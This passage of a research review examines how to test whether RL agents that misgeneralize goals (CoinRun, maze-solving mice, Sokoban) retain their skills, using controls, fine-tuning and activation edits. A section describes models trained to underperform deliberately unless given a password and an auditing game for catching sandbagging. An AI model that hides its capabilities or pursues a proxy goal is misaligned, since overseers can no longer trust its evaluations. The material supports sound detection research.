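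These agents kept collecting shields they no longer needed, but they did not ignore apples. Shah and colleagues place the agents' goal in the middle of a spectrum that runs from always preferring shields to preferring them only while monsters are present. An average could fall in the middle because every agent switches partly to apples, or because some switch completely and others not at all. Dropping the best and worst seeds makes it harder to tell which happened, because it removes the agents most likely to be at either end.

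Lack of practice may also explain some of the missing apples, since the agents trained on 25 steps had little chance to collect apples undisturbed, but it cannot easily explain the extra shields.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used a similar control in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin at the end of each level and a second, the "expert", with the coin in random places. They then let the first agent ask the expert for its next move when it seemed uncertain, and tested the pair on 1,000 levels. Asking for help raised the score, but asking at random moments worked better than asking when the agent was unsure of its next action. The higher score was therefore not evidence that the first agent noticed when the coin was out of place.

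Trinh and colleagues also trained a program on the test levels to choose which of the two agents should move at each step. The combination outscored the expert alone, so the score of an agent trained in the test conditions is not necessarily the best possible.

This result is also good evidence that the misgeneralizing agent kept its skills. The version of the program that saw the game screen used the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The misgeneralizing agent made all the other moves. The pair would have been unlikely to beat the expert if that agent couldn't handle the hazards. But the program may have used the expert at the most difficult moments near a coin, so the result is weaker evidence of the agent's skill there.

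### Difficult levels and unusual agents

Even a perfect agent will fail if it cannot reach the target, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues took their realistic maximum from agents trained on levels like the test levels. In Cheese on a Dish, one of their games, the mouse can be cut off from the cheese by walls or by a dish in a narrow passage, because touching the dish ends the episode. A mouse that runs into the dish on its way to the cheese would look as if it had been pursuing the dish. Leaving out such mazes, or marking them separately, avoids this mistake.

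Test levels may also happen to have more dangerous terrain than the training levels. Running the same layouts with the coin back at the far end checks for this, as long as touching a displaced coin doesn't end the episode early. If the agent survives equally often in both versions, neither the terrain nor the displaced coin has damaged its ability to get through the level. If it dies more often with the coin displaced, the coin's position is responsible, but the coin may have confused the agent, or the agent may have taken a more dangerous route to get it.

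Shah and colleagues nearly ran this check. They tested each CoinRun agent with several ranges of coin positions on levels held back from training, but they reported average reward, which doesn't separate deaths from missed coins.

Finally, the trained agent may be unusual. Testing one agent on more levels gives a more precise estimate for that agent but doesn't show what another training run would produce. Suppose the true rate at which agents get the coin varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average of 10 agents then has a standard error of about 3 points, even if each one plays many levels. Langosco and colleagues report consistent behaviour across several training seeds in their experiments. Trinh and colleagues used 1,000 levels but describe training only one agent of each kind, so their results are less informative about variation between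 training runs.

Similarly, a hand-picked video can show that a CoinRun agent sometimes dodges monsters and then runs past the coin, but only a random sample of videos can show how often. On their paper's website, Shah and colleagues label some clips of CoinRun and Monster Gridworld as cherry-picked and link to randomly selected ones.

The table lists the rival explanation that each control addresses and the main results.

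| Control | Rival explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible coin | The agent gets some coins because it is still pursuing them | Shah and colleagues found nearly the same reward with the coin hidden; Langosco and colleagues found less misgeneralization than in a blind agent |
| Damaged observations | The agent's skills have stopped working | With its view flipped, the sphere agent got stuck; with its normal view, it followed the anti-expert around obstacles |
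| Random policy | The agent is moving aimlessly | The sphere agent scored far below random when it followed the anti-expert |
| Agents trained in the test conditions | The test is too hard for this kind of agent | In Monster Gridworld, agents trained on 100 or 200 steps switched to apples; those trained on 25 steps switched only partly |
| Realistic maximum score | The agent fails because some levels are unsolvable | Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that regret-based training could prevent misgeneralization on the same kind of test levels |
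| Same layout, different target position | The terrain is harder at test | In mazes with identical walls, some agents succeeded or failed depending on where the cheese was |
| Repeated training | One unusual agent produced the result | Langosco and colleagues saw consistent behaviour across training seeds |

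## Testing whether the agent can still do the intended task

None of these controls shows that an agent could have fetched the coin it ran past. To fetch it, the agent would have to recognize a coin that isn't next to the end wall, and then stop, climb or turn back. An agent that always runs right gives no evidence of whether it has these extra skills.

### Two standards for the same failure

Whether the extra skills matter depends on the definition. They don't matter under the definition from Langosco and colleagues, which requires only low reward and goal-directed behaviour. They also don't matter under the definition from Armstrong and colleagues, which requires the agent to behave as if it were maximizing some other reward in both the training and the test levels. Maximizing that reward would look the same as maximizing the intended reward in the training levels, but different in the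 test levels.

Shah and colleagues require the agent to be capable of the intended task. They provisionally define a model as capable of a task in some setting if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. A task that the model already does well without tuning is a goal consistent with its behaviour, so every such goal is also a capability. In goal misgeneralization, the agent is capable of the intended task at test, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

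The sphere agent may meet only the looser standard, since nobody has shown that it can work out the right order by trial and error. We won't know whether it meets the stricter standard until someone tries to tune it.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the programming model Codex, proposed an earlier version of the tuning test. It counts a model as capable of a task if prompting, altering the network or fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can get the model to do it. Success at another task that requires the first one also counts, an idea that later work on language models has developed. But the Codex version compares the amount of fine-tuning data with the amount used in pre-training, the model's initial training on a huge collection of text. Almost any new skill takes little data next to that, so comparing with the data needed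 to learn the same task from scratch is more demanding. The Codex version also allows only techniques that draw on latent capabilities and don't add new ones. Applying that rule requires already knowing whether the model had the capability, which the test is supposed to determine.

### Booking flights with three weights

Shah and colleagues illustrate their definition with an assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. It scores each flight on its cost, its number of stops, and whether any part of the journey is at night. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and books the flight with the highest score.

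Alice's weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights. The assistant searches for weights that reproduce her past choices and happens to find 1, −5 and 2, respectively. The table shows one of the choices it learned from, followed by an invented test.

| Choice | Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
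| Training | Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Training | Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Test | Cost 3, non-stop, day | −3 | 3 |
| Test | Cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

In training, both sets of weights favour the non-stop flight. In the test, both flights are non-stop, and the assistant books the expensive night flight.

Tuning this assistant means changing its three weights. With weights of −1, −5 and −3, it would choose exactly as Alice does, so the intended task is within its capabilities and the bad booking is goal misgeneralization. With weights of 1, 0 and 0, it would always book the most expensive flight. But no weights would make it book the journey with the fewest daytime flights, because none of its features counts them.

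The example also reveals a gap in the definition. A second assistant with the same features and random weights would be just as easy to set correctly, so the first one's training saves no work. Tuning is faster than learning from scratch only if learning from scratch includes designing the features. The comparison makes more sense for a neural network, because training also creates its features. But a network's weights don't have obvious meanings as the assistant's do. Researchers usually tune a network by training it further, although they have redirected some by altering their internal activity.

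### Turning the definition into an experiment

For CoinRun, an experimenter could take several networks of the same design, train each on levels with randomly placed coins, and regularly measure how often it gets the coin in levels kept back for testing. Four starting points would be informative:

- **The misgeneralizing agent**, which is the one under test.
- **A fresh network** with random weights, which shows the cost of learning from scratch.
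- **A scrambled copy** of the agent, with the weights shuffled within each layer. It has none of the agent's skills but keeps the sizes of its weights, in case these alone speed up training.
- **A runner** that trained on levels without coins and got its reward at the end wall. It can run and jump but has never encountered a coin.

If a network needs $N$ steps to reach some chosen success rate and a fresh network needs $N_{\text{fresh}}$, then

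$$\text{saving}=1-\frac{N}{N_{\text{fresh}}}$$

In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured memory in much the same way, by how much faster he could relearn a list of syllables than he had first learned it.

Suppose the fresh network takes 40 million steps to get the coin in 90% of levels, the scrambled copy 38 million, the runner 10 million and the misgeneralizing agent 4 million. The savings are 5% for the scrambled copy, 75% for the runner and 90% for the agent. Most of the agent's saving would then come from its ability to run and jump, which was not in question. Its lead of 6 million steps over the runner would be the evidence that it had also learned something about coins.

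The result depends on the target success rate. A target of 60% would require little more than running, since even the crude policy of Armstrong and colleagues gets 55.5% of randomly placed coins. Whole learning curves are therefore more informative than the saving at a single target. Each starting network should also be trained at its own best learning rate (the size of its training updates), since a rate that suits a fresh network may damage a trained one.

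If an agent is slow to learn the intended task during fine-tuning, that is only weak evidence that it lacks the skill, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the agent sometimes does. Suppose a mouse trained to find cheese heads for the corner so reliably that it takes a different turn only once in 1,000 times. If reaching the cheese requires two such turns, the mouse will get there about once in a million episodes. An untrained network that moves at random could find the cheese sooner. Starting some episodes close to the cheese, or giving the mouse a few demonstrations, would help distinguish a missing skill from a lack of exploration.

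### Rats in a maze without food

Psychologists faced the same problem long before researchers trained neural networks to play games. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points once a day (*Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats*, 1930). One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found none until the eleventh day.

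The rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors, while those that never did improved only a little. The third group performed like the unfed rats until food appeared, and then almost immediately made about as few errors as the rats that had always found food. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had learned the maze earlier without showing it, which psychologists call latent learning.

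The always-fed group was the baseline for learning from scratch, since it had needed many rewarded runs to reach the same level. The speed of the change also matters, because finding food once at the end of a maze can hardly teach a rat 14 separate turns.

Critics noted that even the unfed rats improved somewhat, so something other than food, such as being lifted out of the maze, may have rewarded them. Later experiments gave mixed results. Clark Hull, a leading advocate of the view that learning depends on reward, revised his theory so that the size of a reward affected how an animal performed but not how much it learned. This dispute was mostly about what had taught the rats, and on either view they were already able to run the maze competently before they had a reason to.

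A second kind of experiment tests what a behaviour is for. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type without requiring a press. They then made each rat ill after it ate one of the two foods, until it refused that food. When the lever was available again, rats that refused the food it had delivered pressed less than rats that refused the other food.

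The lever delivered nothing during this test, so the rats could not have learned that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They must have combined what they already knew about the lever with their new dislike of the food. Adams reported in 1982 that rats with much more practice kept pressing regardless, which suggested that their pressing had become a habit. That effect has been hard to reproduce in people, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit et al., 2018) describes five failed attempts.

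Most of the game-playing agents could not pass a test like this, because changing the reward doesn't affect their networks until training resumes. The sphere agent observes its past rewards, so it could in principle have passed, but it kept following the anti-expert, which looks more like a habit than a flexible pursuit of reward.

### Retraining agents that misgeneralized

Two studies trained misgeneralizing agents further, though both aimed to repair the agents and not to measure what they could already do.

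In a study by Armstrong and colleagues, a repaired CoinRun agent got 71.70% of displaced coins, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. After its initial training, the repaired agent explored 50 test levels without reward to work out its two candidate goals. Once a person had picked "get the coin", it practised on levels with displaced coins, using its own estimate of the reward. It practised for 100,000 steps, whereas the standard agent trained for 200 million. An agent that pursued both candidate goals at once, without a person choosing between them, got 65.42%.

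So little practice is fair evidence that the agent already had most of the skills it needed. A fresh network would probably still have been playing badly after 100,000 steps, but Armstrong and colleagues did not report training one, so we don't know how much faster the agent learned. They also give only the final score, so we can't tell whether more training would have improved it.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained a mouse to find cheese in the Procgen maze, with the cheese placed within a region around the upper right corner. After 50 million steps, they ran the mouse in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and had GPT-4, a language model, compare pairs of its attempts. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train the mouse for the last 25 million steps, in the original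 mazes. A second mouse trained on the ordinary reward for all 75 million steps.

Retraining improved the mouse's performance on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere for seven of the ten region sizes, and made little difference for the other three. The mouse improved without further training on the test mazes, which suggests that it could already find cheese in unfamiliar places. However, a mouse that trained with the cheese in a larger region had already practised finding it in many squares. When the cheese was always in the same place, retraining did not help. This doesn't show that the mouse lacked the skill, because going to the corner still led to the cheese in every maze it trained on.

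The second mouse is a good control for the total amount of training, but not for learning from scratch. No study of goal misgeneralization appears to have compared the learning curve of a misgeneralizing agent with that of a fresh network. The agents that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained entirely on distinguishing levels could provide the fresh network's curve. Getting the other curve would require tuning their misgeneralizing agents on the same levels.

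### How quick is quick?

Recent work on language models has measured the cost of tuning much more carefully. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure it as an amount of information. For a model with weights $\theta$, the cost of reaching a score $\delta$ on a task $T$ is the length of the shortest program that gets the model there:

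$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The program $P$ contains whatever adapts the model, such as a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights, so we can compare quite different kinds of tuning by program length. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the shortest program found gives only an upper limit on it. A failed search, like slow tuning in a maze, does not prove that the capability is absent.

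On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the pre-trained model Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Without adaptation, the pre-trained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared tuning from pre-trained weights with tuning from random ones, which the maze and CoinRun studies did not do. With the best tuning they found, the smaller Olmo3-7B reached 67.6% from its pre-trained weights and 1.1% from random ones. On a test of following instructions, the figures were 68.5% and 26.6%. A network that starts with no skills can evidently score quite well on some tests after tuning, so the baseline has to be measured separately for each task.

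They found no principled point at which adaptation stops being small, so they report full curves of performance against the amount of adaptation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the same problem for tests of dangerous capabilities: there is always another way to improve the score, so it is unclear how much effort testers should make.

The result of this test also depends on the training method. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) adjusted only 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, in the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Reinforcement learning raised the model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy worked solutions, reached only 83% with the same 13 parameters, so using it alone would have underestimated what the model could do.

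Finding a tiny change to the weights can still take a lot of training. The reinforcement learning run made three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, or about 90,000 attempts. Qwen may also have encountered similar problems in pre-training, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge. Training only a few parameters doesn't always recover full performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, while closing 95% of it took thousands or tens of thousands of parameters. Experimenters should therefore report the number of examples, the number of training steps and the size of the change separately.

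### Revealing a skill or teaching it

Even quick tuning can teach a model something new. To check for this, experimenters need models whose hidden skills they already know. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained language models to hide capabilities unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, experimenters can measure how well a model does without any tuning. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used such models in a contest where one team made five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team tried to identify the underperformers.

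The second team fine-tuned each model on a single correct solution from a stronger model. This fully restored the hidden skills wherever they tried it, and a later check showed that it would also have worked on a model they had missed. But some honest models improved too, one by 10 percentage points on difficult science questions. The team kept whichever stage of training gave the largest improvement on the test itself, which biases all the gains upwards.

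Tuning can also raise a model's score by more than the model was hiding. The model the team had missed deliberately underperformed on computer security puzzles. The password raised its score by 13 points, but tuning raised it by about 35. Tuning must have done more than undo the underperformance, either by teaching the model something or by bringing out skills that the password did not.

Tic-tac-toe gives the clearest example of models learning from the tuning itself. After tuning on one demonstration, most of the models won nearly every game. Their opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had been shown. An agent in CoinRun could likewise succeed by repeating moves if an experimenter tuned and tested it on the same few levels.

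Tuning on one task and testing on another ensures that the demonstration can't contain the answer. Tuning on a single science solution raised the security puzzle score by 17 points for a model that underperformed on many tasks, but solutions to other tasks did not help the model that underperformed only on the security puzzles. An honest model also gained 10 points on reasoning puzzles after tuning on a programming solution, so improvement on a different task does not prove that a model was hiding anything. It does suggest that the model already had the skill, since a programming solution is unlikely to teach it to solve reasoning puzzles.

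Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, look for the difference in the course of training. They record how badly the model predicts each new example before training on it, and subtract what the same number of examples would cost the finished model:

$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

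Here $\ell$ is the prediction error on example $i$ in bits, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average error on new examples. If the prediction errors on four examples are 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits in turn, and the finished model's average is 0.5, the model has absorbed 5 − 4 × 0.5 = 3 bits of information that helps it with new examples. Training on random answers gives a total near zero, because nothing in them helps the model predict new examples.

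When a model already has a skill, one example may be enough to show which skill the task calls for. If a model can answer "What is 2 + 2?" with either "4" or "a simple addition problem", the example only has to show which one is wanted. In such cases, the information gained per example falls steadily as the training set grows. When the model has to learn the skill, the gain per example can rise at first, because early examples are of little use until the model has seen enough others. *Bits That Count* reports this difference across several families of models, and finds that bringing out an existing skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level.

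The best evidence that these patterns reflect prior skill comes from experiments that change what the model knows. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model a relevant skill beforehand, such as multiplication, cut the information it needed for a later task by a factor of 10 to 100. One weakness of the measure is that it depends on the training algorithm. Another is that learning the format of an answer can produce a misleading early burst of progress, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

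The method so far covers only supervised fine-tuning, but a similar check is possible for the CoinRun and maze agents, which learned by reinforcement. An experimenter could train an agent to fetch coins anywhere, retrain it to run to the end wall, and then measure how quickly fine-tuning restores coin-fetching. If a misgeneralizing agent learned to fetch coins about as quickly as this retrained agent, that would be good evidence that it already had the skill.

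## Inspecting and altering the network

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so a skill that appears afterwards may be new. Researchers can also leave the weights alone and study the activations, the numbers a network computes as it turns a picture of a maze into a choice of move. If the activations still encode the position of the cheese when the mouse walks past it, the network has not simply failed to detect the cheese. If changing a few activations sends the mouse somewhere else, the network can find routes to more than one destination. The edit involves no training, so it cannot have taught the network this skill.

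### When the mouse takes the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) inspected and altered a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which detect patterns in small patches of an image. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse it controls sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

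Mini and colleagues first asked whether a maze's layout predicts whether the mouse goes to the cheese or to the corner. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path joins any two squares. The paths to the cheese and to the corner split at what they call the decision square. They ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 random mazes, then discarded mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese in the region where it was placed during training, leaving 5,239 mazes.

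The mouse got the cheese 71.4% of the time, so always guessing that it would was right equally often. This success rate is evidence of retained capability. The mouse had never found cheese outside the corner region in training, and it had to leave the route to the corner to get it, so few of these successes can be accidents.

The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that turns measurements into a probability, to three features of each maze:

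- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The model predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of held-out mazes, making over a third fewer errors than always guessing that the mouse would get the cheese. The mouse was less likely to get the cheese as each distance grew. Leaving out the distance to the corner reduced accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other two distances reduced it by less than one percentage point.

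Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues different goals in different circumstances, and that seeing cheese nearby causes it to pursue the cheese. A mouse that planned well would generally care about the number of steps to the cheese, not the straight-line distance, because it cannot walk through walls. But the two distances are strongly correlated, and the straight-line distance from the decision square had little or no effect in several networks trained with other cheese regions.

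The statistics are also consistent with a loss of skill. A mouse that gets lost on long routes, or that recognizes cheese less reliably far from the corner, would show the same pattern.

### Channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid that roughly corresponds to the picture of the maze, for a total of 32,768 numbers. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids for mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels in which high values followed the cheese. The network's activations therefore reflect the cheese's location even in places where it never appeared during training.

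To find out whether the later layers use this information, they ran the network on one maze, recorded the values of the 11 channels, and inserted them while the network was processing another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should often change the mouse's move.

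Across 200 mazes, inserting channel values from a maze with the cheese in a different position changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases. Values from a maze with the cheese in the same position changed it in 11%. The channels therefore affect the mouse's choice largely through the position of the cheese, though they evidently carry other information too.

Another test gave weaker support. Mini and colleagues measured how much the swap changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, and repeated the measurement with 11 other channels picked at random.

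| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Swapping the cheese channels still had about 70% of its effect when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's position. They suggest they may have picked channels with an unusually strong influence on the mouse's moves in general. Averaging over all squares probably also dilutes the effect, because most squares are not junctions where the cheese's position would matter.

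### Redirecting the mouse with one number

Mice that reliably reach the corner, like those of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, show that they can navigate to one place. Editing the cheese channels tests whether a mouse can also navigate to other places.

Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one of the channels, number 55, to +5.5. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Sometimes it ignored the edit instead, much as it sometimes ignores cheese.

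They measured the effect with a score called normalized path probability. If the direct path from the start $s_0$ to a target square $s_t$ takes $t$ moves, the score is

$$P_{\text{path}}(s_t\mid\pi)=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

where $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability that the mouse makes the right move at step $i$. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the mouse walks straight to the target, and taking the $t$-th root makes long and short paths comparable. A mouse that makes each correct move with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.9 whether the path has 5 steps or 50.

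Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and aimed the edit at each square in turn. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 with all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also process the cheese's position in ways they had not found.

These scores are not success rates. With a probability of 0.647 at every step, the mouse would walk a 20-step path without deviating only about once in 6,000 attempts, although it might often arrive after correcting a mistake. The score can also hide a failure at a crucial junction. If the mouse makes 19 of the 20 moves with a probability of 0.95 but takes the crucial turn only 1% of the time, it scores 0.76, higher than the average for either edit, yet it almost always goes the wrong way. Experimenters should therefore also report how often the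 mouse arrives.

The unedited network's score is needed as a baseline because the mouse will pass some squares on its way to the corner anyway. Redirection worked less well for targets farther from that route, but the edits raised the score at every distance.

When edits redirect the mouse to only some targets, they are evidence of retained skill only for those targets. When an edit fails, the mouse may be unable to find the way, the edit may be too crude, or the mouse may still be heading for the corner. Placing real cheese on the target square helps to separate these explanations. If the mouse goes to the real cheese but not to an edit aimed at the same square, the failure comes from the edit.

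Mini and colleagues also tried to remove the cheese's influence. They recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activations as the mouse moved. In 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. It often behaved as if the cheese were gone, so the edit is an internal counterpart to the invisible coin in CoinRun. In a few mazes, however, the mouse behaved differently than it did with the cheese actually removed.

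Adding the same difference did not make the mouse seek cheese more. In a similar edit for the corner, adding the difference drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Adding and subtracting a difference evidently does not simply strengthen and weaken a goal, so an edit's failure in one direction is weak evidence about whether the network has that goal.

### Changing a plan in Sokoban

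In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. This requires more planning than walking to a different square, because a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game through reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of how its moves affect the board.

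Probes are small classifiers trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and which way. Probes that read the activations did far better than probes that read the board directly, which suggests that the information was in the activations and the probes weren't just computing the answer from the board.

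Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as expected if the agent was improving a plan.

The researchers then edited the plans. They built levels that could be solved by a short route or a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They altered the activations to mark the short route as one the agent would never use and to point the first step along the long route. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using probes with random weights. The table gives the success rate in 200 levels of each kind, for edits at each of the network's three layers.

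| What the edit changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's path, random edit | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's path | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's path, random edit | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often and varied widely, so merely disturbing a network can send an agent along another route. The trained edits still did much better. They are also stronger evidence of skill than the mouse's path scores, because the agent had to finish a difficult task after the edit.

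The edits changed the agent's route but not its goal of solving the puzzle. The same method could be useful on an agent that misgeneralizes. If a probe shows a complete, workable route to the wrong place before the agent moves, the agent probably did not fail because it lost the ability to plan.

### Information that a network may not use

A probe can find information that has no effect on behaviour. Arghal and colleagues reconstructed a language model's map of a grid from its activations and could usually place the goal to within two squares, even on their largest grids. Reading the map required a nonlinear probe. On grids 11 squares wide, it identified 75.7% of squares correctly, while a linear probe managed 39.1%. A more powerful probe finds more information, but it is also harder to rule out that the probe is computing some of that information itself instead of reading it from the activations.

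The researchers then replaced activations with ones from a grid in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had decoded the map, did not redirect the model. The edit changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, either in the description of the grid or immediately before the model's answer.

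The probe had therefore found a readable copy of the goal's position, but that copy didn't control the model's moves by itself. The failed edits don't show that the model ignores the goal, since it may store the same information in several places. Similarly, if a probe could detect a displaced coin from a CoinRun agent's activations, that would show that the agent registers the coin to some extent, but not that it could use this information to fetch the coin.

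### The CoinRun critic and the permeable wall

Langosco and colleagues looked for signs of the coin in the critic, a different part of their CoinRun agent. The training algorithm, PPO, trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates guide training but do not determine the agent's moves at test time.

The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers also mapped how sensitive the estimates were to each part of the image, and found them at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin. The critic had apparently learned to predict reward from the place where the coin used to be.

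This helps explain why training did not teach the agent to seek the coin, but it does not show that the actor cannot detect the coin. Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall and showed that what the actor pursues can differ from what the critic rates most highly. The critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall, so an actor seeking the highest estimate should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, the agent ran through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got there.

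The agent never stopped at the wall in 114 trials, so such stops must be rare. If it stopped there 3% of the time, it would have only about a 3% chance of producing this result. The result favours "move right" over "go to the wall" as the agent's goal. It adds little evidence of skill, except that the agent survived the hazards on the way.

Interventions can also reveal that an agent has confused two objects. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, intervened on an agent that plays Minecraft. The agent mistook a villager in brown clothes, standing still under green leaves, for a tree trunk and punched the villager to death. Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. It could also be called a failure of recognition, because the agent may still have been trying to collect wood.

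### Agents that choose and reach targets separately

In all these networks, the same weights may be involved in both choosing a destination and getting there. Some planning agents use separate components for the two. A generator proposes targets, which are situations the agent could try to bring about. A planner then selects one, and a separate policy tries to reach it. This lets an experimenter count bad choices of target separately from failed attempts to reach one.

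Suppose that an agent succeeds only if it chooses a suitable target and then reaches it:

| Conditions | Chooses a suitable target | Reaches a suitable target | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Test with worse choices | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Test with worse navigation | 90% | 45% | 40.5% |

The overall scores in the two tests are almost the same, but the separate rates show what went wrong in each.

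Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, measured something similar in a small grid game. The agent has to cross a field of lava, collect a sword and a shield, and then defeat a monster. The generator can propose two kinds of impossible target. Some could never occur, such as a grid with no agent in it. Others are impossible only from the agent's current situation, such as being without the sword after collecting it, since the agent cannot drop either item.

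In an agent called Skipper, about 3% of the proposed targets could never occur and about 5% could not be reached from where the agent stood. The game is small enough to calculate exactly which targets the agent can reach and in how many steps. Zhao and colleagues could therefore measure the errors in the agent's distance estimates and how often it set out for an impossible target.

They then added an evaluator that learns how many steps a target will take. If the agent moves from situation $s$ to $s'$ while aiming for target $g$, the evaluator updates its estimate $D$ by the rule

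$$D(s,g)\leftarrow 1+D(s',g)$$

The estimate is 0 once the agent reaches the target and infinite if the episode ends first. Repeated updates push the estimate for an impossible target ever higher, so the agent learns to reject it. The evaluator has to train on the generator's proposals as well as on situations the agent has experienced, because otherwise it would never learn about targets that cannot occur.

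Skipper trained on 50 levels, and Zhao and colleagues tested it on new ones with different amounts of lava. With the evaluator, Skipper estimated distances more accurately, pursued impossible targets less often, and did better on the new levels. This suggests that some of its failures without the evaluator came from choosing bad targets rather than from poor movement.

Even a low rate of impossible proposals can affect many plans. If 8% of targets were impossible and an agent chained five at random, about a third of its chains would contain at least one impossible target. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that LEAP, an agent that plans such chains, failed so often on 12-by-12 grids that the results were hard to analyse, so the thesis presents results from 8-by-8 grids instead.

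A proxy goal, however, may be reachable. An evaluator of this kind would accept the top-right corner of a maze, for example, because the agent can usually reach it easily. To detect goal misgeneralization, the experimenter would also have to record which reachable targets the agent chooses and whether they serve the intended goal.

The two rates are not fully independent either, because an agent that navigates worse at test time may rightly reject targets it would have chosen in training. To measure navigation by itself, an experimenter could give the reaching policy the same list of targets in both conditions instead of letting the planner choose them.

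## Comparing performance with separately measured skills in language models

A prompt can ask a language model to do just one part of a task, so experimenters can test its skills one at a time without retraining it or looking inside it. If the model does each part well alone but does badly on the whole, a lack of those skills is a less likely explanation. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned this comparison into a score. They call it goal-directedness, meaning a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve the goal in its prompt:

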